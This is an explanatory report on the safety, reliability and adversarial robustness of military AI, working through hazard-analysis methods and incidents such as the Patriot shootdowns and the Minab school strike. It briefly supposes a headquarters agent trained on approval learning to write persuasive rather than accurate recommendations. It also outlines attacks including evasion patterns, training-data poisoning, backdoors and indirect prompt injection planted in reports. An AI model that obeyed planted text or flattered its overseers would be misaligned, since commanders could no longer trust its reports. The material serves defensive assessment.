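# Safety, Reliability and Adversarial Robustness of Military AI: Internal Failure and Hostile Manipulation

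## What safety, reliability, security and robustness mean

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as steering drones, picking vehicles out of video, sorting intelligence reports and proposing targets. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts. When Ukraine flew small drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, human operators picked the final target groups, but onboard software could correct the flight path and identify targets after the radio link dropped.

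A wrong output from a military AI system can kill people. The system can fail without enemy action, because of a poor design, thin training data, a coding error, a confused operator or unexpected weather, or an enemy can make it fail. Engineers use different terms for these two problems, but the terms overlap enough to cause trouble when someone has to decide whether a system is fit to use.

### A drone and an agent

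In a hypothetical example, a small armed drone patrols a stretch of front line and sends video to an operator. An onboard image model draws a box around anything in each frame that it classifies as an armoured vehicle. The operator looks at the box and decides whether to strike, and the drone cannot release its munition without that decision. US policy would class the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) includes "cuing potential targets to operators" in that category as long as the operator still chooses the target.

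Developers train the model on examples instead of writing a rule for what a tank looks like. They collect images, perhaps 200,000 of them, and people mark the armoured vehicles. The model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns pixel values into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. A training program compares each score with the human label, computes a penalty for the mismatch, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the penalty. After millions of rounds, the average penalty over the training images is low, and the developers choose a cut-off, say 0.8, above which the drone draws a box. Nothing in this procedure ties the score to armour, tracks or guns. If most of the tanks in the training images stood in mud, the mud may raise the score.

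A language-model agent starts from a similar kind of training, on text instead of images. The model learns to predict the next fragment of a document, and further training makes it follow instructions. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a loop. *AI Forge*, a 2026 research guide from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes agents that cycle through setting goals, planning, using software tools and updating a memory. Suppose the brigade headquarters runs an agent that gathers the drone's alerts, looks up other reports and drafts a recommendation for the staff. The image model's mistake is a wrong or missing box on a frame, but the agent can make a mistake at its third step that nobody notices until the fortieth. DARPA treats tracing such failures back to their cause as a separate research problem. The agent also receives both its orders and the reports it reads as text,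 so it may follow a sentence planted in a report as if it were an order. Planted text could therefore change the agent's task, while a painted tarpaulin might fool the image model but cannot change what task it performs.

### Five properties

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Taken literally, this definition would make every weapon unsafe. Directive 3000.09's entry on weapon safety rules refers to *unintended* death or injury, which is closer to what people mean. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) relies on the international definition, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable",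 which requires somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable and for what use. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, argues that nobody can assess a military system in the abstract. The drone's risks over empty desert, for example, differ from its risks over a valley full of farm machinery. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as a cut-off set so low that the drone draws boxes around tractors.

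Reliability, written R(t), is the probability that a system works without failure until time t under stated conditions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current US policy on AI in national security, defines it more loosely, without a probability or a time period, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Under both definitions, reliability depends on the conditions, so if a drone is 98% reliable over summer farmland in daylight, its reliability in snow is still unknown.

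Security is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, alter, disable or steal a system. The usual breakdown, which the White House also adopts for AI, is confidentiality, integrity and availability. An enemy who copies the drone's weights breaches confidentiality, one who swaps the model file breaches integrity, and one who jams the video link with radio noise breaches availability. Hack-resistance is narrower and covers how well the software, networks and hardware withstand unauthorised access and control.

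Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps performing when an opponent chooses its inputs or data to make it fail. DARPA defines it as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack from "a thinking adversary". "Robustness" alone often means something else. The White House memorandum defines it as the ability to hold a level of performance under varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions, and its definition does not mention an enemy. Under the memorandum, a vendor could correctly call a drone robust because it copes with fog, dust and a cracked lens, even if a pattern designed to defeat its model works every time.

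Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr (2004) tried to put most of these terms into one scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They used "dependability" as the umbrella term for availability, reliability, safety (defined as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), integrity and maintainability. Security in their scheme combines availability, integrity and confidentiality.

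People still use the causal chain from their scheme daily. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an *error*, which is a wrong internal state. An error may lead to a *failure*, which occurs when the service the user receives stops being correct. In the drone, the fault might be a training set with no snow in it, the error a score of 0.3 for a tank on a white hillside, and the failure a missing box on the operator's screen, which may or may not lead to harm.

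The scheme predates modern image models and fits them a little awkwardly. A programmer can point to the line of code that causes an ordinary bug, but a trained model's "fault" is spread over millions of weights, each with the value that training gave it. People can argue at length about whether the data, the training method or the requirement was at fault.

### How the properties come apart

A drone can be reliable and still unsafe. Suppose its written requirement is "flag armoured vehicles", and its model does so correctly 99 times in 100. Armoured ambulances and friendly carriers are also armoured vehicles, so the model draws boxes around them and the test team scores those boxes as correct. An operator who has eight seconds to decide and is used to trusting the boxes may then kill a medical crew. More accuracy would not help, because the danger comes from the requirement. Khlaaf and Myers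 West insist that safety has to cover harm that arises "due to the system intent itself", as well as harm from things breaking.

Suppose a much worse model misses four armoured vehicles in ten, and the unit using it knows this. The unit removes the drone's munition, uses the model's detection boxes only to decide where to point a better camera, and never treats an empty screen as an all-clear. The drone is unreliable but does almost no harm. If a convoy commander later starts taking an empty screen to mean the road is clear, the same miss rate becomes a serious hazard, even though the model hasn't changed.

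The glossary of Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels *while meeting mission objectives*. A system that avoids all risk by never engaging a target does not meet this definition.

The third combination, reliable in tests and easily fooled, needs some arithmetic. Suppose testers run the model on 10,000 fresh images from the expected theatre and it gets 9,800 right. They have estimated

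P(f(x) = y), with x drawn from the expected conditions,

where f(x) is the model's answer for image x and y is the true answer. The estimate is 0.98, and with that many images it is a good one. Adversarial robustness concerns a different quantity:

P(f(a(x)) = y for every change a that the enemy can make).

If doing nothing counts as one of the available changes, the second number can never exceed the first, but it can be far lower. For example, a certain printed tarpaulin might push the score of nearly any tank below the cut-off. No such tarpaulin appeared in the 10,000 images, so the 0.98 would still be a valid measurement, even though the model would miss almost every tank covered with one. Testing on another 100,000 ordinary images would estimate the first number more precisely but would not measure the second.

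Resistance to hacking is also different from adversarial robustness. The tarpaulin fools the drone's model without touching its software, so securing the computer would not prevent the error. Conversely, an intruder who controls the video feed can erase the boxes after the model has drawn them correctly, however hard the model is to fool. A security failure may still lead to a robustness failure later, because an enemy who steals the model's weights can test tarpaulins on a copy.

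### Who chooses the conditions

The clearest difference between internal failure and hostile manipulation is whether an adversary chooses the conditions the system meets. In an internal failure, those conditions come from weather, terrain, wear and ordinary human error, none of which deliberately targets the model's weaknesses. An operator can therefore use the model's error rate to estimate how often it will fail. If the model gets one scene in 10,000 wrong and a flight covers 500 scenes, the operator should expect about one error every 20 flights, and a commander can decide whether that risk is acceptable.

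An opponent who discovers that scene will try to stage it on every flight. The model and its flaw are unchanged, but the old frequency no longer predicts how often the model will fail. DARPA adds that serious adversaries interact with a system repeatedly over time, learn its weaknesses and adapt, and that an adversary that is itself an AI system could make thousands of probing attempts a second.

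Official definitions group internal failure with hostile manipulation, and there is some reason for this. Directive 3000.09 defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. A single sentence lists the possible causes, which include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors, as well as enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (faking one), decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the list repeats the one in the directive's earlier version, so the Pentagon has grouped the two since at least 2012.

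That wording dates from January 2023. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, so anyone basing a decision on the exact text should check for a reissue.

Because the definition includes the word "perceived", a failure has occurred if an operator wrongly believes someone is spoofing the drone and stops using it, even if every component works. "Failure" refers to function, while the directive calls the harm an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Both terms are necessary for cases like the armoured-ambulance drone, which performed as designed when judged against its written requirement but still produced an unintended engagement.

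The broad definition makes sense for a commander, because a patrol that drives into a tank the detector missed is in the same danger whether fog or a tarpaulin hid it. The directive accordingly calls for confidence that weapons will work both in realistic environments and "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The White House memorandum likewise defines AI incident response to cover both intentional and unintentional degradation, including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks.

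The causes also mix in practice. An enemy who knows that the model fails in fog can wait for fog without tampering with anything, or make smoke to try to cause the same failure. Jamming may push the drone into a backup mode containing an old bug that no test reached. US Senator Gallego (2026), writing about the coming update of the directive, raised the possibility that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger a friendly-fire incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", because the United States could lose access to bases or airspace as a result. An investigator might at first mistake such an incident for an accident.

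A single list of failures is adequate for deciding what a system must survive, but it is a poor guide to which evidence applies to each failure. Flight hours and random test images provide evidence about the first half of the directive's list, but about jamming, spoofing and decoys only to the extent that someone in the test was trying to defeat the system.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

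AI laboratories often use "safety" differently, to mean either alignment, which is getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, or a model's refusal to help with harmful requests such as designing a weapon. A buyer cannot tell from high scores on both whether the headquarters agent will confuse two grid references. Refusal can even work against the military user, because a brigade's agent that declines to discuss targets is failing at its job even though a laboratory would count the refusal as safe.

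Khlaaf and Myers West call this shift "safety revisionism" and think it is harmful. In safety engineering, they write, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings hazardously in a particular use, measured against a threshold set by someone outside the engineering team. Their example of such a threshold is the safety integrity level. A protective function at level 2 may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed; at level 4, between 0.001% and 0.01%. If the drone had an interlock to block a strike near friendly vehicles, an engineer could say which level it had to meet and look for evidence that it did. The laboratory claims they criticise, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", include no number and no definition of catastrophe.

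A military official who reads "safety case" expects a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's framework uses the term for something that helps to set targets, which confuses setting a threshold with proving that a system meets it. Officials may then trust the familiar term and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and Myers West also see political harm. US Vice President JD Vance has dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in favour of building things like reliable power plants, and they answer that safety engineering is a large part of why power plants are reliable.

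Khlaaf and Myers West write as committed critics. The AI Now Institute sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until better evidence exists, and their paper treats much talk of AI systems' intentions as speculation. On intentions, though, the case for using "safety" more widely has some force. DARPA's guide states that many AI failures "are not software bugs in the classic sense" but failures of intent. Sometimes the training objective did not capture what people wanted, and sometimes a model learned something that worked in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. If developers trained the headquarters agent on how often officers accept its recommendations, it could learn to write persuasive recommendations instead of accurate ones. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would find none, yet the agent would plainly be a hazard in the ordinary engineering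 sense. Khlaaf and Myers West's own definition seems to cover this case, because it includes harm from the system's intent.

The other argument for the laboratories is that a company releasing a general-purpose model does not know whether it will be used in a military headquarters or a homework app, so it cannot analyse the hazards of a specific use. It can test the model's general tendencies, and it is reasonable to do so. But this is a better reason to run the tests than to call them safety tests. The critics are right that results gathered before anyone has chosen a use cannot show that a system is safe in that use.

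Existing terms are enough to distinguish these meanings. DARPA places failures of intent under "AI control", and the White House memorandum uses "steerability" for the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum also defines reliability, robustness, controllability and AI security. It does not define safety, although the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E.

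## Listing the hazards and the threats

An assessor cannot test the drone against harm in general, so the first step is to list the specific outcomes that must not happen. Safety engineers usually start with conditions that could hurt someone, while security engineers start with people who might attack. The two groups often work separately and use different terms, and each group's list includes dangers that the other's misses.

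### The hazard list

For US weapons, the hazard list follows MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), which sets out eight steps. The programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, looks for ways to reduce it, applies the ones it chooses and checks that they work. Someone with the right authority then formally accepts the remaining risk, and the programme keeps the list current for the rest of the system's life.

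In the standard, a *mishap* is the harmful event that a hazard could lead to, and its definition refers to unintentional death, injury and damage. This wording fits attacks badly because it does not specify whose intention counts. If an enemy tricks the drone's operator into hitting an ambulance, the enemy intends the deaths but the operator does not.

The analyst gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level. "Catastrophic" covers a possible death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. "Negligible" covers injuries that cost nobody a day's work and losses under $100,000. Probability runs from "Frequent", for something likely to happen often in the life of one item, down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix turns each pair into a risk level:

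| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A strike on a friendly ambulance is graded Catastrophic, whether it kills one person or fifty. Risk in the Catastrophic column never falls below Medium unless designers eliminate the hazard, and they cannot claim to have eliminated it through doctrine, training or warnings.

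The standard also ranks controls by effectiveness. For the drone, the best control is a design that lacks the hazard, such as an unarmed version that only helps to point a camera. The next best is a design change (a smaller warhead), followed by an engineered device (an interlock that blocks release near a friendly radio beacon), a warning on the operator's screen and, last, procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards, so teaching operators to look carefully would not be enough to address the ambulance problem.

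An "acceptable" risk is one that the designated authority is willing to accept, although a user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such limits should be set through democratic deliberation. They point to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people and thought a technologist's role ended with measuring the risk.

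A change to the standard in September 2023 widened the harms that programmes must consider. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, it added a definition of civilian harm that includes damage to the essential services civilians depend on, as far as programmes can practicably consider it. The drone's list should therefore cover water tankers as well as ambulances.

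### Grading software by its control

For software, the standard replaces the probability level with something else. Estimating how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best", and past failures of one program say little about a different one. The analyst asks instead how much control the software has, and picks one of five categories:

- Category 1 software controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to detect a problem and step in safely.
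- Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately.
- Category 3 software needs someone to complete its command, or supplies information for critical decisions, and the system has redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition.
- Category 4 software informs decisions where the possible harm is minor.
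- Category 5 software has no role in safety.

Category 2 fits better than category 3, because an operator who sees the scene only through the model's boxed video is hardly an independent check on the model. The drone's contractor would probably argue for category 3, because the operator has to complete the release.

The choice of category affects the budget. Category 2 with Catastrophic severity gives a criticality index of 1, which requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Category 3 with the same severity gives an index of 2, which does not require the code analysis. If the programme skips any index 1 work, it has to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must therefore either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

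This scheme is hard to apply to trained models, because analysing the code reveals almost nothing about how the weights will handle an ambulance. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes an effort by the Army's aviation and missile safety office to adapt the process. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon technical group found 62 gaps in the standard. In October 2024 the Pentagon had not yet decided whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it, or cancel it in favour of a non-government one.

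### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. The usual vocabulary for AI threat models comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report separates predictive AI, such as the drone's image model, from generative AI, such as the language model inside the headquarters agent.

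They sort attackers' aims into the usual security categories of availability, integrity and confidentiality, but call the last one privacy. An enemy attacking the drone might feed the model images that take unusually long to process (availability), make it miss a tank (integrity), or learn enough about the model to build a copy (privacy). Attackers of generative models can have a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions a developer put on the model.

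An attacker's access matters just as much. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, of the model, of the source code and of the inputs to a deployed model, the ability to send queries and see the answers, and "label limit". The last is a restriction, covering attackers who can insert training images but cannot choose their labels. An enemy soldier with paint can control some of the drone's inputs without access to a computer.

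These capabilities determine which attacks belong on the list. Evasion needs control of the inputs, and poisoning needs control of training data or of the model itself. A backdoor usually needs access at both stages, since someone has to plant the trigger during training and later show it to the drone. Privacy attacks mostly need the ability to query the model. For generative models, the main classes are poisoning, direct prompting by a user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are placed in material the model reads. NIST's index lists indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and the assessor should probably do the same, because a planted report could stall the headquarters agent, corrupt its recommendation, or make it leak a patrol route.

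Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box analysis mainly as a worst-case test. For a front-line drone, the worst case is quite likely because the enemy can recover drones that crash. For the agent, which runs on a guarded server, it might be reasonable to assume that the attacker knows less.

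NIST's scheme excludes conventional cyberattacks on the computers around a model, such as the use of a stolen operator password, and flaws that cause trouble without an adversary, such as poor performance in fog. An assessor who copied its index into a threat model would therefore omit both. The scheme also sets no level of tolerable risk.

### Starting from the unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that many accidents happen without any component failing. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded. The software then shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the false signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the accident around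 a control loop: false feedback led the computer to register a landing, and it then issued a command that was unsafe in the air.

The analyst lists the losses that matter and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who commands what and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if given when it shouldn't be, not given when needed, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command or keep the system from carrying out a safe one.

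Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe a state of the whole system. They do not allow words like "unsafe" and "unintended", which leave open what the bad state is. Directive 3000.09's "unintended engagement" would fail this rule. For the drone, an acceptable version might be "the drone has an armed munition aimed at a vehicle that is not an enemy combat vehicle".

The security version, STPA-Sec, keeps the same steps and adds deliberate causes to the scenarios at the end. The analyst lists both a mislabelled training image and a forged video feed as reasons the operator might mistake an ambulance for an enemy carrier. The analyst can then look for a control that deals with both, without first having to guess every possible enemy.

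STPA deliberately gives no likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities make sense only for failures that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and humans do not follow one. That seems too strong for ordinary mistakes, since testers can count how often operators accept a wrong box. The argument is more convincing for an enemy, who changes tactics after learning what works. But a programme with 60 scenarios and money to fix 20 still has to rank them. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking by the losses involved, which helps little with an armed drone because most of the scenarios end in a death.

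Another criticism, made in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, is that the method neglects problems that affect security but not safety, such as breaches of data confidentiality. This is only partly fair, because the handbook lists the loss of sensitive information as an example of a loss. But a diagram of commands and feedback does not show where copies of the model's weights are stored, so an analyst could easily overlook their theft.

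Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, in less time and for less money. This calls for some caution, because the record is perfect and comes from the method's own advocates. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because new users may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The quality of an analysis evidently still depends a good deal on who does it.

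For the drone, MIL-STD-882E gives the grades (Catastrophic, control category 2, criticality index 1) and STPA-Sec identifies the causes. The table traces the hazard of a munition aimed at the wrong vehicle through the control loop.

| What goes wrong | Internal cause | Hostile cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows a target box around an ambulance | Labellers marked ambulances as armoured vehicles | An enemy planted mislabelled images in the training set | Correct the labels and retest; trace the origin of every image |
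| The operator acts on an old picture | The video link lags by four seconds | An enemy replays earlier video | Put a tamper-proof time stamp on each frame and block release on old ones |
| The drone obeys a release command that nobody gave | A bug repeats an earlier command | An intruder forges a command | Number each command and reject repeats; verify the sender |
| The operator's order to hold fire does not arrive | A hill blocks the radio | An enemy jams the radio | Require a fresh go-ahead signal until the moment of release |

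Some controls, such as the tamper-proof time stamp, cover both causes. Numbering the commands would stop the bug but not a forger who can guess the next number, so the third row needs two controls.

### Where safety and security pull apart

The last control in the table creates a new problem, because anyone who can jam the radio can now keep the drone from firing. The foreword to MIL-STD-882E warns that measures "optimized for only one discipline may create hazards in other disciplines". Leveson and Thomas give a civilian example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device in every rental car aboard, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

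Safety and security place conflicting demands on a drone's remote stop. A safety engineer wants the stop to be easy to trigger, ideally by anyone who sees the drone heading for the wrong vehicle, but a security engineer worries that an enemy who learns the signal could ground every drone in the sector. Requiring a secret key would guard against this, but a friendly unit without the key could not stop an attack on itself. One compromise is to require the key for an order to land but not for a "hold fire" signal, since a forged "hold fire" would cause only a missed shot. That works for a patrol drone, but not for a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, where a missed shot may be the worst outcome on the list.

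Security patches can put test evidence in doubt. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official accepts the risk of a particular system configuration, and a patch changes that configuration. The old test results may still apply, but someone has to show that they do. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware that forces buy over decades, patches that arrive every few weeks or months, and AI models that developers may update within hours. If a full round of tests takes six weeks and patches arrive every four weeks, the unit must fly either software with a known hole or software that nobody has fully tested. Designers can ease the problem by isolating the radio software from the image model, so that a radio patch leaves most of the evidence valid. Isolation does not help when the model changes, because retraining can alter its output on any image.

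Stopping is not always safe either. Directive 3000.09, as reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), requires a weapon that cannot stay within the limits set by its commanders and operators to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is sensible on a test range, but in combat a missile-defence system that pauses for operator input may let the missile through, and a driverless ambulance that halts whenever it is uncertain could strand its patients under fire. Landing when uncertain is also a good rule for the patrol drone at home, but near the front line it could give the enemy an intact copy of the model.

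An analyst using STPA can catch these cases, because the method involves checking whether a missing command could be dangerous and assessing hazards under worst-case conditions, but only if the analyst includes enemy fire among those conditions. MIL-STD-882E requires an assessment in every system mode. Its examples of modes include storage, transport and "operation", so a peacetime patrol and a firefight both count as operation unless the analyst separates them. Different stopping rules for patrol and combat would help, but an operator could then leave the drone on the wrong setting, or an intruder could change the setting.

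## Failures without an attacker

In 2003, a Patriot battery on the wrong setting killed a US Navy pilot over Iraq, though no enemy had tampered with it. Patriot batteries use radar and missiles to protect troops on the ground from aircraft and ballistic missiles. During that year's invasion, they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard. Their software contained no machine learning. It classified each radar track using rules that programmers had written, based on features such as speed, height and course.

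### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado bomber was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's radio query, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area. They had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

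After that, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone brought the launchers to a ready state. *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. A ballistic missile appeared on the screens, but the track was false, probably caused by interference between neighbouring Patriot radars. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit a Navy F/A-18. Unlike the first accident, in which a crew had accepted a wrong label and fired, this one happened without anyone deciding to fire.

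The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but none came. During the invasion, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries' radars millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. At a rate of one error per million encounters, two million encounters would produce about two errors.

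In a trained model, engineers would call this distribution shift, meaning that the data the model receives in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on. The Patriot had no training data, but its rules were written for a sky full of enemy missiles, and in 2003 almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### The USS Gettysburg

The crew of a US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake in the Red Sea shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024. The USS Gettysburg was escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman when its crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement and fired a missile at each within about a minute. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's command investigation, which found the incident entirely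 avoidable and traced it to a rapid series of missteps on top of a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, dates from the 1980s and also runs on written rules. It can engage targets automatically, but that night the captain gave the order. The system contributed mostly through missing information, because equipment that should have told the crew which tracks were friendly was not working properly. Unlike the Patriot crew, who believed a screen they should have questioned, the Gettysburg's crew had good reason to question theirs. But with a suspected missile a minute or two away, they had little time to resolve any doubt, and they seem to have assumed it was part of the attack they were expecting.

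### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published counts of the dead range from about 156 to 175, including about 120 children, and there has been no final count, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. ProPublica noted in March that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

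The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

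A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published its findings on 17 September. The physical details here come from YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an activist outlet's article that quotes the mission's report at length. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If that is right, the missiles worked as intended, and the failure came earlier, when the building was put on a target list and not removed.

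#### How the building got onto the list

The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. According to those people, military records still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

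Maven Smart System, made by the data-analytics company Palantir, is a targeting and intelligence platform that brings drone, satellite, radar and text data together on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the platform in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, adds that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Unlike the Patriot and Aegis cases, this case involved modern AI somewhere in the process, although the old label on the school was an ordinary database entry.

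The Los Angeles Times (summarised by The Decoder) reported that investigators found two central failures. Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note about them. The people choosing targets missed the note because the systems holding the information were not connected.

Almost none of this is on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). Anyone can check the wall, the website and the missile fragments, but the claims about the wrong label, Maven's recommendation and the staff's overconfidence rest on unnamed people. Of these, the outdated data has the best support, because the New York Times reported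 it as a preliminary US finding as early as 11 March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The overconfidence has the weakest support, because it requires a judgement about what other people were thinking.

The claim that staff were cut is partly supported. An October letter from the Office of Representative Crow (2026) says Central Command had one full-time civilian-harm staff member, down from more than ten, but the letter also attributes this to reports. It does not show that a full team would have looked at this site on the first day of a war.

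The official evidence may also be incomplete. In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that military leaders had held off for months on ordering the standard intelligence review that would help establish what happened (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, 2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published its findings, and Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

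#### What the UN mission found

The mission asked the US government for information and a meeting but got no reply, so it judged the planners without seeing their files. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective, and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on an anti-war news site, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. Recklessness means that the planners knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead, even if they did not intend to hit one.

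A defender of the planners could answer that someone who reads "naval facility" in an official record is not aware of any such risk. Responsibility then depends largely on what the display showed. If it gave the date of the last check next to each target, a planner who approved a ten-year-old entry knowingly ignored its age. If it gave only a name and a priority, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the display or decided that nobody needed the date. The mission could not know which information the planners saw.

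The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, reports that the mission found the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. AP and Lotz do not mention this finding. If it is correct, the strike followed intelligence about a person as well as an outdated entry about a building, so the outdated entry explains less of what happened.

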